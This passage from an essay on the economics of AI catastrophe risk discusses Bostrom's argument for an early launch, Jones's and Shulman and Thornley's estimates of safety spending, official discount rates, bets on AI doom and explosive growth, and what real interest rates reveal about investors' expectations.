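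The harshest criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns how others might use it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says the prospect of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without having to defend it as advice. He also objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

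Häggström emphasises that, in the model, launching immediately can be optimal even at a 95% risk. That is true when safety research achieves nothing, but if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the optimal wait is more than 15 years. His complaint about consent is stronger, because no calculation of average benefit shows who has the right to impose the risk.

Kulveit had also predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague argument for acceleration, and Bostrom admitted this was plausible. He said an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds of an operation and leave the choice to the patient. But the paper's conclusion says without qualification that risky surgery is the right comparison for developing superintelligence. A policymaker who read only that page could easily miss that the comparison leaves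 out future generations.

### Children who will soon be born

Bostrom contrasts existing people with possible future generations whose existence depends on our choices. A child due next spring fits neither group well. She doesn't exist yet, but she will be born whether or not governments slow AI down, unless somebody launches a system that kills everyone first. It seems arbitrary to count newborns but not babies who are about to be born.

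Suppose we can launch superintelligence now with a 20% risk or wait ten years, by which time research will have cut the risk to 7%. The average person alive today can expect 1,120 more years if we launch now and about 1,020 if we wait. A child due in five years could expect to live to 73 without superintelligence.

| How we count the child if she is never born | Expected years if we launch now | Expected years if we wait |
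|---|---|---|
| As a life of zero years | 1,120 | 1,220 |
| Not at all | 1,400 | 1,220 |

Including children who will soon be born can't settle whether to launch the technology now or wait, unless we first decide whether never being born counts as a loss. The person-affecting and impersonal views disagree about this. If it is a loss, such a child is better off if we wait. If it isn't, she is better off if we launch now, because she will exist only if the launch succeeds.

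Even if we treat never being born as a loss, the children of the next ten years wouldn't change the result in this example. Each living person loses about 100 years by waiting and each of these children gains about the same, so changing the result would take nearly one birth for every person alive. But it's hard to justify counting only ten years of births. A child born after the later launch date gains about 180 years from waiting, and births over a century would probably outnumber the people alive today. Counting all of those children would make waiting the better choice.

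## What should governments spend now, and on whose behalf?

A government can slow a dangerous technology down, and it can also pay to make it safer. How much it should pay depends on what a small cut in the risk of death is worth, how much safety the money buys, and whose deaths count.

### What a statistical life is worth

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It isn't the price of any particular person's life, and almost nobody could pay that much to escape certain death.

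Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death or by observing the choices they make, as Shulman and Thornley explain. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

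Jones values a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, the average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The payment is large, but it protects some 40 years of remaining life and people could spread it over a decade or two. The estimate is less reliable for a risk this large, though, because 1% is 100 times the risks in the wage studies and surveys, and people run out of money as the risk grows.

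### How much to spend on AI safety

In his earlier work, Jones asked how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In his 2025 paper, he assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as Covid's. Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid, so the comparison shows only that people have accepted costs of this size before.

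In his model, everyone faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of, say, ten years. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar spent that way does no more good than a dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into

s/(1 − s) = E × R × L.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and R is the risk of extinction. L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, L is about 180. E, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

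Jones sets E at 0.01, which he considers a cautious guess. It means that 1% more spending would reduce a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. The result is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so society should spend roughly 1.8% of GDP on making AI safer.

The full model lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how these results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

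| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

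The last row adds as many future people as there are people alive now. Jones gives each of their lives twice the value of an average American's remaining life, because they would be newborns and the average American is about 40. Including them nearly doubles the spending, even though longtermists have far more future people in mind.

Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying the other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. The average rose to 18.4% when he counted one future generation, and to 20.7% when he instead left future people out but allowed risks of up to 10%.

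In a third of the original runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it, so even the first dollar does more good as ordinary consumption. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending drops to zero when the risk is below about 0.24%. The 1.8% figure therefore isn't a true minimum, although Jones gets it by multiplying what he describes as lower bounds.

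### A problem with the 15.8%

Jones's main result doesn't fit the value he places on a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, that reduction is worth only 0.6 years. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth just 1.8 years.

The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix its units. It counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but only one year of the consumption people lose to fund it. The table shows the spending level the same equation gives when all ten years of lost consumption are included. The corrected figures and Jones's figure for a 10% risk are calculated from his formula.

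| Case | Jones's equation | With ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| 10% risk | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 1% risk, counting one future generation | 29.5% | about 5% |

The correction affects whose interests justify the spending. Jones concludes that people who care only about themselves should want to spend heavily. The corrected figures support this at a 5% risk, where the best share is 8.3%, and at a 10% risk. Jones cites 5% and 10% as the median answers in a survey of AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded. At a 1% risk, the case for spending depends on counting future people. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably much too high as well.

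Governments may still be right to spend money on a 1% risk. The corrected result is zero mainly because Jones assumes that safety is extremely expensive, with a whole year's GDP removing only half of the removable risk. The first few projects might be far cheaper. If the first $100 billion removed a tenth of the removable risk, or 0.05 percentage points, it would save 165,000 American lives in expectation, worth about $1.65 trillion at $10 million each.

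### Does money make AI safer?

Nobody has measured how much AI risk falls when spending rises. In his discussion of Jones's paper, Lashkari questioned its effectiveness figure of 0.01. He also doubted the comparison with Covid, because everyone could see who was dying in the pandemic and what the response cost. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what governments would be buying.

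Another difficulty is the scale of the spending, since Jones's 15.8% of American GDP would be more than $4 trillion a year. AI safety is a small field, and no government could spend that much on it without hiring people who know little about it. The average dollar would then achieve much less than a dollar from the first grants.

Lashkari also questions whether safety spending and AI development are separate choices. Most leading proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If a safety rule delays a useful product, its cost includes the lost benefits as well as the inspectors' salaries. If safety research makes AI more reliable, companies may adopt it faster, which could add to the danger.

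He suggests climate policy as a better comparison than Covid. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the disasters more concrete. Spending a similar share on AI would be a huge increase, though we can't work out the right amount from one country's climate budget.

Some of the outcomes that worry Lashkari don't involve deaths, such as AI concentrating political power or taking away work that gives people's lives meaning. The value of a statistical life doesn't account for either, so a government that relied on it alone would spend too little on preventing them.

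### The case for people alive today

Shulman and Thornley use the same value of life to assess a specific set of policies. They argue that the kind of cost-benefit analysis American agencies already use for road safety and pollution justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes, even if future generations are given no weight.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next 100 years, they adopt Toby Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

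0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 83%,

which leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe. A constant risk of 1.85% per decade adds up to 17% over a century. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, each American's risk is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6% of Americans will die of other causes within the decade, which brings the figure down to about 1%. That is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

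The weakest step is assuming a constant rate of risk. If the danger from AI comes mostly in the 2030s or later, the risk this decade is lower than 1%. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this, but reply that governments will probably be better prepared by then. Many AI researchers and company insiders now expect the danger sooner, and if they are right, the 1% figure is too low. Ord's numbers are also one careful person's judgements, not measured frequencies.

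Shulman and Thornley then estimate what a decade of prevention would cost.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other defences against pandemics | $176 billion |
| Monitoring wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | $10 billion |
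| Total | about $320 billion |

They round the total up to $400 billion and assume that spending it would cut the risk of global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives in expectation. At the Transportation Department's lowest value of $7 million per life, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion today.

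About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if nobody else is counted. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. If each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, that cut would bring benefits of more than 20 times the cost.

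The argument depends on the package cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim clearer but gives no evidence for it. On Jones's assumptions, $400 billion would reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.005 points if his figures refer to American GDP. At Shulman and Thornley's most cautious valuation, that reduction would be worth $32 billion, far less than it cost. They consider cheaper projects and three dangers rather than AI alone, but the twentyfold gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the effectiveness of spending is.

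The case for the pandemic part of the package is much better supported and doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost.

AI receives only 3% of the money, although it accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. At the most cautious prices, the $10 billion for AI would be worth spending if it had at least a one-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe this decade. That is a low requirement, provided the research doesn't also speed up dangerous AI.

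### On whose behalf?

The calculation so far counts only American deaths. Counting everyone in the world would multiply the expected lives saved by about 24. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. So a government can justify much more prevention by counting foreign lives or persuading other governments to pay, without taking any view about future people.

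A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would go much further. Shulman and Thornley say it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To pay for this, it could raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley also think it would be wrong to impose these sacrifices on them.

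They also argue that spending more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies would achieve little, because returns diminish rapidly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak cuts that total by half a percentage point. If wastewater monitoring has already halved the chance that an outbreak destroys civilisation, safer research cuts the total by only a quarter of a point.

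A longtermist can reply that a small remaining risk may still matter enormously. If Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives depend on our survival, cutting the risk by a further one in a million would save 100 billion of them in expectation. The pathogen example shows why returns diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough to offset so many expected lives. We need another reason to reject the extra spending, such as Thorstad's doubt that humanity would survive long enough to have so many descendants, or a limit on what a government may demand from its citizens.

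Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to policies that pass a cost-benefit test, partly out of respect for other citizens and partly because people won't trust a movement that might use the state to override them. I think this is right for elected governments, though a rule about what those governments may do doesn't settle how much the future is worth.

### Refuges and what voters would pay

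Some projects would do almost nothing for people alive today. The main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. It would save too few living people to justify its cost in the usual way, even if it greatly improved humanity's chance of recovery.

The test also gives extinction no special weight. Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, but only a 0.1% chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. An agency that counts expected deaths will therefore give nuclear war a higher priority than a longtermist would.

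Shulman and Thornley would still have governments fund longtermist projects, based on what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. In one precedent, when assessing rules on access to buildings, the US Justice Department considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for projects like refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

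The $5 is an illustration, not a survey result. The two surveys that Shulman and Thornley cite measured moral judgements and didn't require participants to give anything up. One found that people tend to think it is good to create happy people, and the other is Schubert and colleagues' study of Parfit's question. In Coleman and colleagues' newer survey, Americans gave preventing extinction a low priority, which suggests that they wouldn't pay very much for it.

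Jones's 15.8% would cost about $13,400 per American a year, more than 2,000 times the $5. The two sums pay for different things, since Jones's spending would also protect the people who pay for it. But the gap shows how little a government could do for future generations alone if ordinary voters set the amount and their average was near $5. A useful survey would ask people whether they would accept a specific tax increase in exchange for a specific cut in risk. Their answers would still be imperfect evidence, because they wouldn't have to pay the tax they agreed to.

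### Official discount rates

Governments already decide how much later benefits count whenever they choose a discount rate. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US guidance on assessing regulations, agencies were told to use rates of both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced these in November 2023 with a single rate of 2%. For effects in the distant future, the rate fell gradually, reaching 1.1% for 2164 to 2172, according to The National Law Review.

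President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 version (EDGI, *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*), and the office did so in February 2025. Going by the effective dates in *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new rules had applied to proposed regulations for less than a year and to most final ones for two months at most. In April 2025 the budget director also restored the 1992 version of a separate circular on federal programmes, with immediate effect (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

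Britain has moved the other way. The Green Book, the government's guide to assessing public projects, used a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years. The government cut this to 3% in 2026 after an independent review by two economists (University of York, 2026). Freeman and Groom explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) that the old rate included 1% for "catastrophic risk", a mixture of existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete. Nobody had specified how much each part contributed to the 1%.

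They recommend replacing it with a 1% charge for ordinary projects, whose benefits tend to be largest when the economy is doing well. Projects that protect society in a disaster would instead get a reduction of half a percentage point, bringing their rate to 1.5%. Pandemic preparedness is one of the review's examples. Research to prevent an AI disaster might qualify by the same logic, though the review doesn't mention it.

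The table shows what $1 million of benefits in 100 years would be worth today under each set of rates.

| Official rates | Value today |
|---|---|
| US, 2003 rules (now restored), at 7% | $1,150 |
| US, 2003 rules (now restored), at 3% | $52,000 |
| US, 2023 rules, starting at 2% | At least $138,000 |
| UK, before the 2026 cut, 3.5% falling to 2.5% | $51,000 |
| UK review, ordinary projects, 3% falling to 2.25% | $78,000 |
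| UK review, protection against disasters, 1.5% falling to 0.75% | $339,000 |

The choice of discount rate matters a great deal for nuclear waste or climate change, but much less for a catastrophe that might happen within ten years. If Shulman and Thornley used a rate of 2% instead of 7%, their most cautious estimate of the benefits would rise from $646 billion to about $1.04 trillion. The benefits depend far more on whether the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points or 0.005.

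For projects that could transform the economy, or whose effects last more than 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials fully analyze how people's welfare would change rather than rely on a standard discount rate. They also say that irreversible outcomes such as extinction call for methods based on option value. Their advice fits transformative AI well because AI could change the growth rate that the discount rate depends on.

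### Laws for future generations

Some governments have gone beyond discounting and passed laws about future people. Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner who can review these bodies' work and make recommendations, but can't overrule their decisions.

The best-known dispute involving the Act was over a new stretch of the M4 motorway near Newport. The commissioner opposed the road, and the Welsh first minister rejected it in 2019. He cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much the Act contributed. The Act would have even less influence over the most dangerous technologies, because the British government keeps control of defence and nuclear energy.

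UN member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, promising to take the interests of future people into account, including in how they manage new technologies. The declaration covers the whole world but isn't legally binding, so a country that breaks this promise faces no penalty, and future people have no way to complain.

I know of no decision about a risky technology that clearly depended on either of these texts or on an official discount rate. The American rules of 2023 had little time to affect any such decision. When AI companies delayed models in 2026, the reported reasons were security, reliability and export controls, all of which concern people alive now.

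## What does a bet on catastrophe or explosive growth reveal?

Someone who says in a survey that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity loses nothing by exaggerating, but if she bets on a number she doesn't believe, she will probably lose money. Several people have now bet on whether AI will end the world or cause explosive economic growth, and anyone who buys a long-term government bond is in a sense betting on the same things. But it takes some care to work out what the bettors believe.

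### From odds to beliefs

In an essay of 1926, Frank Ramsey, whose rule economists use for discounting, described an old way to measure a belief: offer the person a bet and find the worst odds she will accept. Suppose she risks an amount a to win an amount b if some event happens, and the event has probability p. She can expect to win p × b and lose (1 − p) × a. The two are equal when

p = a/(a + b).

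A bet's implied probability is the probability at which its odds would be fair to a bettor who values money equally in every outcome. If a bettor risks $1 to win $4 if an event happens, the implied probability is 20%. She presumably thinks the event has at least a 20% chance, and whoever takes the other side presumably thinks it has at most that. Someone who thinks the chance is 21% and someone who is certain the event will happen would both take her side, so one accepted bet gives only a limit on what a person believes. To find her actual estimate, we would have to keep offering her worse odds until she refused.

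Ramsey knew that money makes the method inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person and some people like or dislike betting. Another problem is that a bet can protect against a loss. A homeowner who pays $1,000 for a year's insurance on a $200,000 house has in effect bet that it will burn down, at odds that imply a 0.5% chance. She may think the true chance is 0.2% and still be wise to pay. According to *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, the economist Noah Smith made this objection to betting as a test of belief, arguing that a bet's value to a person depends on how it fits with everything else they own.

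Smith was answering the economist Alex Tabarrok. In *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, Tabarrok (2012) wanted the election forecaster Nate Silver to bet publicly on his predictions. People who talk nonsense lose such bets more often, so betting taxes them. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok added that the tax also reduces the supply of nonsense, because people think harder before they speak. He accepted that Smith had once arranged his bets so that he couldn't lose, but replied that most personal bets are too unusual to offset elsewhere. This reply is fair for a bet on an election, but it works less well for a bet on the end of the world, which resembles a product that banks sell every day.

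### The prepaid bet

A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on human extinction can't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan got round this in January 2017 by paying $100 up front to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky can use the money in the meantime, but he must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

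If we ignore interest, Yudkowsky gains when $100 is more than (1 − p) × $200, which means that p, his probability of doom, is above 50%. But he keeps the money for 13 years, and money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year. Suppose he can earn 5% a year after inflation. His $100 would grow to about $189 by 2030, so he gains if

189 > (1 − p) × 200,

which is true for any p above about 6%. The table shows how much the result depends on the return he can get.

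| Yearly return after inflation | Chance of doom above which the pessimist gains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Even the 6% overstates what the bet reveals, because it assumes that Yudkowsky gets some use out of the money before the world ends and that his only alternative is to do nothing. If he already had savings earning 5%, he could spend $100 of those instead. He would then be $189 poorer in 2030 if the world survived, whereas taking Caplan's $100 would leave him $200 poorer. The bet would therefore be a bad deal however likely he thought doom was. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and suggested that the real point was to get two well-known thinkers to state their predictions publicly.

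We learn even less about Caplan. If the world ends, he loses the $200, but he would also lose money in a savings account. So he only has to compare the two in a world that survives, where $200 is better than $189. A person who thought doom was 90% likely, but meant to save the $100 anyway, should make the same choice. Caplan seems to have understood this, since he described the wager as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% after inflation.

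Yudkowsky also warned that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, and he half-jokingly hoped to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

### Colbourn's two bets

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accepted much harsher terms. One of his opponents, Vasco Grilo, had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. Grilo had since come to think that animal welfare was a better cause, and he doubted that AI would kill us soon. In 2024 he paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports, hoping to have more to give to animal charities later. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted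 for US consumer price inflation between April 2024 and December 2027. The money is due in January 2028 and goes to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

Colbourn made a second bet in 2026, this time with Caplan. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he has paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. The table compares the three bets, assuming the pessimist could earn 5% a year after inflation. The last column shows what each bet would cost a pessimist who secretly expected no catastrophe, discounted to the date of the bet.

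| Bet | Paid at once | Repaid if people survive | Yearly interest after inflation | Pessimist gains if doom is likelier than | Cost to someone bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 6% | $6 |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 40% | €6,700 |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | At least 19% | About 40% | About $170 |

All three bets double the optimist's money, but they differ in how long the optimist has to wait for it. Yudkowsky could have made his bet just for the publicity, at a cost of $6. Colbourn's bet with Grilo is much better evidence of sincerity, because few people who thought AI was harmless would give up €6,700 to fund a campaign against it.

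The bet still doesn't show that Colbourn puts doom above 40%. He told Grilo that AI as capable as people was at most five years away and would then bring a 90% chance of doom, but in the discussion of the bet he put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%. He said his main motive was to signal how worried he was, and that money in 2024 was worth far more to PauseAI than double the amount in 2028. If he's right about the value of early money, the bet was worth taking even with no chance of doom.

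Other readers thought he should have taken an ordinary loan. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that the cryptocurrency-backed loans he could get cost around 10%. One critic complained that people who accept bad odds for publicity make all bets less useful as evidence of belief.

It is just as hard to infer Grilo's beliefs from his side of the bet. He put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. But he also calculated that the bet was worthwhile compared with investing at 5% if he had a 60% chance of being repaid, so someone thousands of times more worried about extinction could have made the same bet.

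Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This argument works against someone who is nearly certain of doom and cares only about spending. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% has an even chance of surviving with the debts. Colbourn also wants to prevent the catastrophe, and a pessimist with that aim has better uses for the money than personal enjoyment.

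### Betting on explosive growth

A bet on explosive growth doesn't require anyone to pay in advance, because the winner can collect afterwards if people survive. Five people agreed to such a bet on the social network X on 15 and 16 August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that American GDP per person, after inflation, will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet that it won't. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists the stakes, which rise with consumer prices.

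| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

The implied probability of fast growth is 60,000/300,000, or 20%. Bluffing would be expensive at these stakes. If Albanie privately gave fast growth a 5% chance, he would expect to lose $18,750. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok repeats his line that a bet is a tax on nonsense. He thinks both sides are making serious claims, but he would side with Moll.

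The 20% would be the right dividing line if a dollar were worth the same to the bettors whoever won. But the fast-growth side gets paid only in a world that may be much richer. Let m be the value of an extra dollar in the fast-growth world, compared with its value in the ordinary one. MacAskill risks $1 to win $4, so he gains when 4 × m × p is more than 1 − p, which means

p > 1/(1 + 4m).

How far m falls depends on how much richer the winner becomes and on the curvature of utility, γ.

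| Winner's income in the fast-growth world, compared with the ordinary one | Dividing line if γ = 1 | If γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 20% |
| 15% higher | 22% | 25% |
| Twice as high | 33% | 50% |
| Five times as high | 56% | 86% |
| Ten times as high | 71% | 96% |

The break-even probability shifts for both sides. If Moll expects to be twice as rich in the fast-growth world and his γ is 1, he could give that world a 30% chance and still be right to bet against it, because the dollars he paid out would matter less to him there. The bet settles as soon as official figures show the required growth, when incomes might be only a little higher than before, so the smaller adjustments may be the better guide. But people who saw growth of 15% a year and expected it to continue would already feel much richer than their current incomes would suggest.

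Some people would be poorer, however, because output per person can soar while a translator or programmer loses her job. A dollar would then be worth more to her. If her income halved and her γ were 1, she should bet on fast growth whenever she thought it more than 11% likely, because the bet would insure her against the lost income. If MacAskill wins his bet, Moll will pay $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. The value of winning to MacAskill therefore depends on how much good such a gift could still do by then, which is unclear.

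An earlier bet tried to deal with this problem. In 2023 Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to accelerate growth enormously, that world output would not rise more than 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* sets the stakes at $2,000 against $500, which again implies a probability of 20%, but the payout changes with the share prices of America's 500 largest companies until the bet ends. Caplan tied it to shares because $2,000 would be a trivial sum if Barnett was right. If share prices and Barnett's income both rose tenfold and his γ were 1, the larger payout would exactly offset the fall in what each dollar was worth to him, and 20% would be the correct implied probability. With a γ of 2, it would offset only part of that fall. The 2026 bet adjusts only for consumer prices, so it lacks this protection.

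### Interest rates as a larger bet

Investors in financial markets have far more money at stake than any of these people. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to bring either extinction or explosive growth, inflation-adjusted interest rates would be very high. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, while those who expect to be dead have no reason to save. With less saving, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders.

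The argument uses the Ramsey rule, this time to predict what rates will be instead of recommending a rate for governments:

real interest rate = pure rate of time preference + yearly extinction risk + γ × growth.

With a pure rate of 1% and a γ of 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and colleagues compared rates on inflation-linked bonds with growth in several rich countries, and used forecasts from 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth tends to go with higher long-term rates. But their data come from ordinary economies, so applying the pattern to 30% growth is a large extrapolation.

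Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, when they reported a ten-year real interest rate of 1.6% in the United States. In 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong.

The 31% figure makes the test look more sensitive than it is, because it assumes that investors are certain. If they instead assign probability q to their savings becoming worthless to them within ten years, through extinction or extreme abundance, a ten-year bond has to pay an extra −ln(1 − q)/10 a year to compensate them.

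| Chance that savings become worthless within ten years | Addition to the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 23 |

A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, roughly what Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has suggested, would add only about one percentage point to real interest rates, which often move that much for other reasons.

Real interest rates have risen recently. On 23 November 2026 the ten-year American real rate was 2.78%, about a point higher than a year before, and the 30-year rate was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. Four days earlier, a government auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds reached 2.903%, the highest result since July 2002 according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). If investors' beliefs about AI caused the whole increase since January 2023, it would correspond to about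 an 11% chance that savings become worthless within ten years.

Rates can also rise for more ordinary reasons. Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* (2026) attributes a jump in bond yields in mid-November to stubborn inflation and the expectation that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate. Technology companies are also borrowing heavily, which can push rates up even if nobody expects 30% growth. And the ten-year real rate was even higher in January 2000, at 4.41%.

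Current rates are evidence against the most extreme expectations. Even if the entire 2.78% compensated investors for the chance that their savings become worthless, and none of it reflected impatience or normal growth, that chance would be only about 24% over ten years. So if the model is right, investors as a group don't think a catastrophe or an explosion of wealth is more likely than not in the next decade, though they might still think it has a 10% chance.

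### Why rates could mislead

The model may also be wrong. AI could make people less sure of their future incomes and so lead them to save more, which would push rates down. With a γ of 2, if growth varied from year to year with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the rate would be about two points lower than if growth were steady. Decker (2025) argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones, and that people may want to save for them if the things money can buy keep improving. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could remove the effect of growth on rates, but the effect of extinction risk would remain.

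Rates could also rise because people compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, an effect the simple rule omits. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that people who are wealthier when it arrives will control a larger share of its labour. This competition raises one-year rates in the model to between 10% and 16%.

The most serious difficulty is that an informed investor has little to gain from betting on catastrophe. She profits from higher interest rates only if other people come to share her fears while there is still time to spend the money. She can also save less, but even a billionaire can't spend enough to change world interest rates. Tens of millions of ordinary savers would have to change their plans, so long-term rates may reflect their expectations more than the knowledge of the best-informed traders.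 An investor who expects an AI boom in which property keeps its value doesn't face this problem, because she can buy shares in chip makers and get rich, as some have.

Many things affect interest rates, so one way to pick out the effect of AI is to look at how rates move when news about it arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On the simple argument, impressive new models should have pushed yields up.

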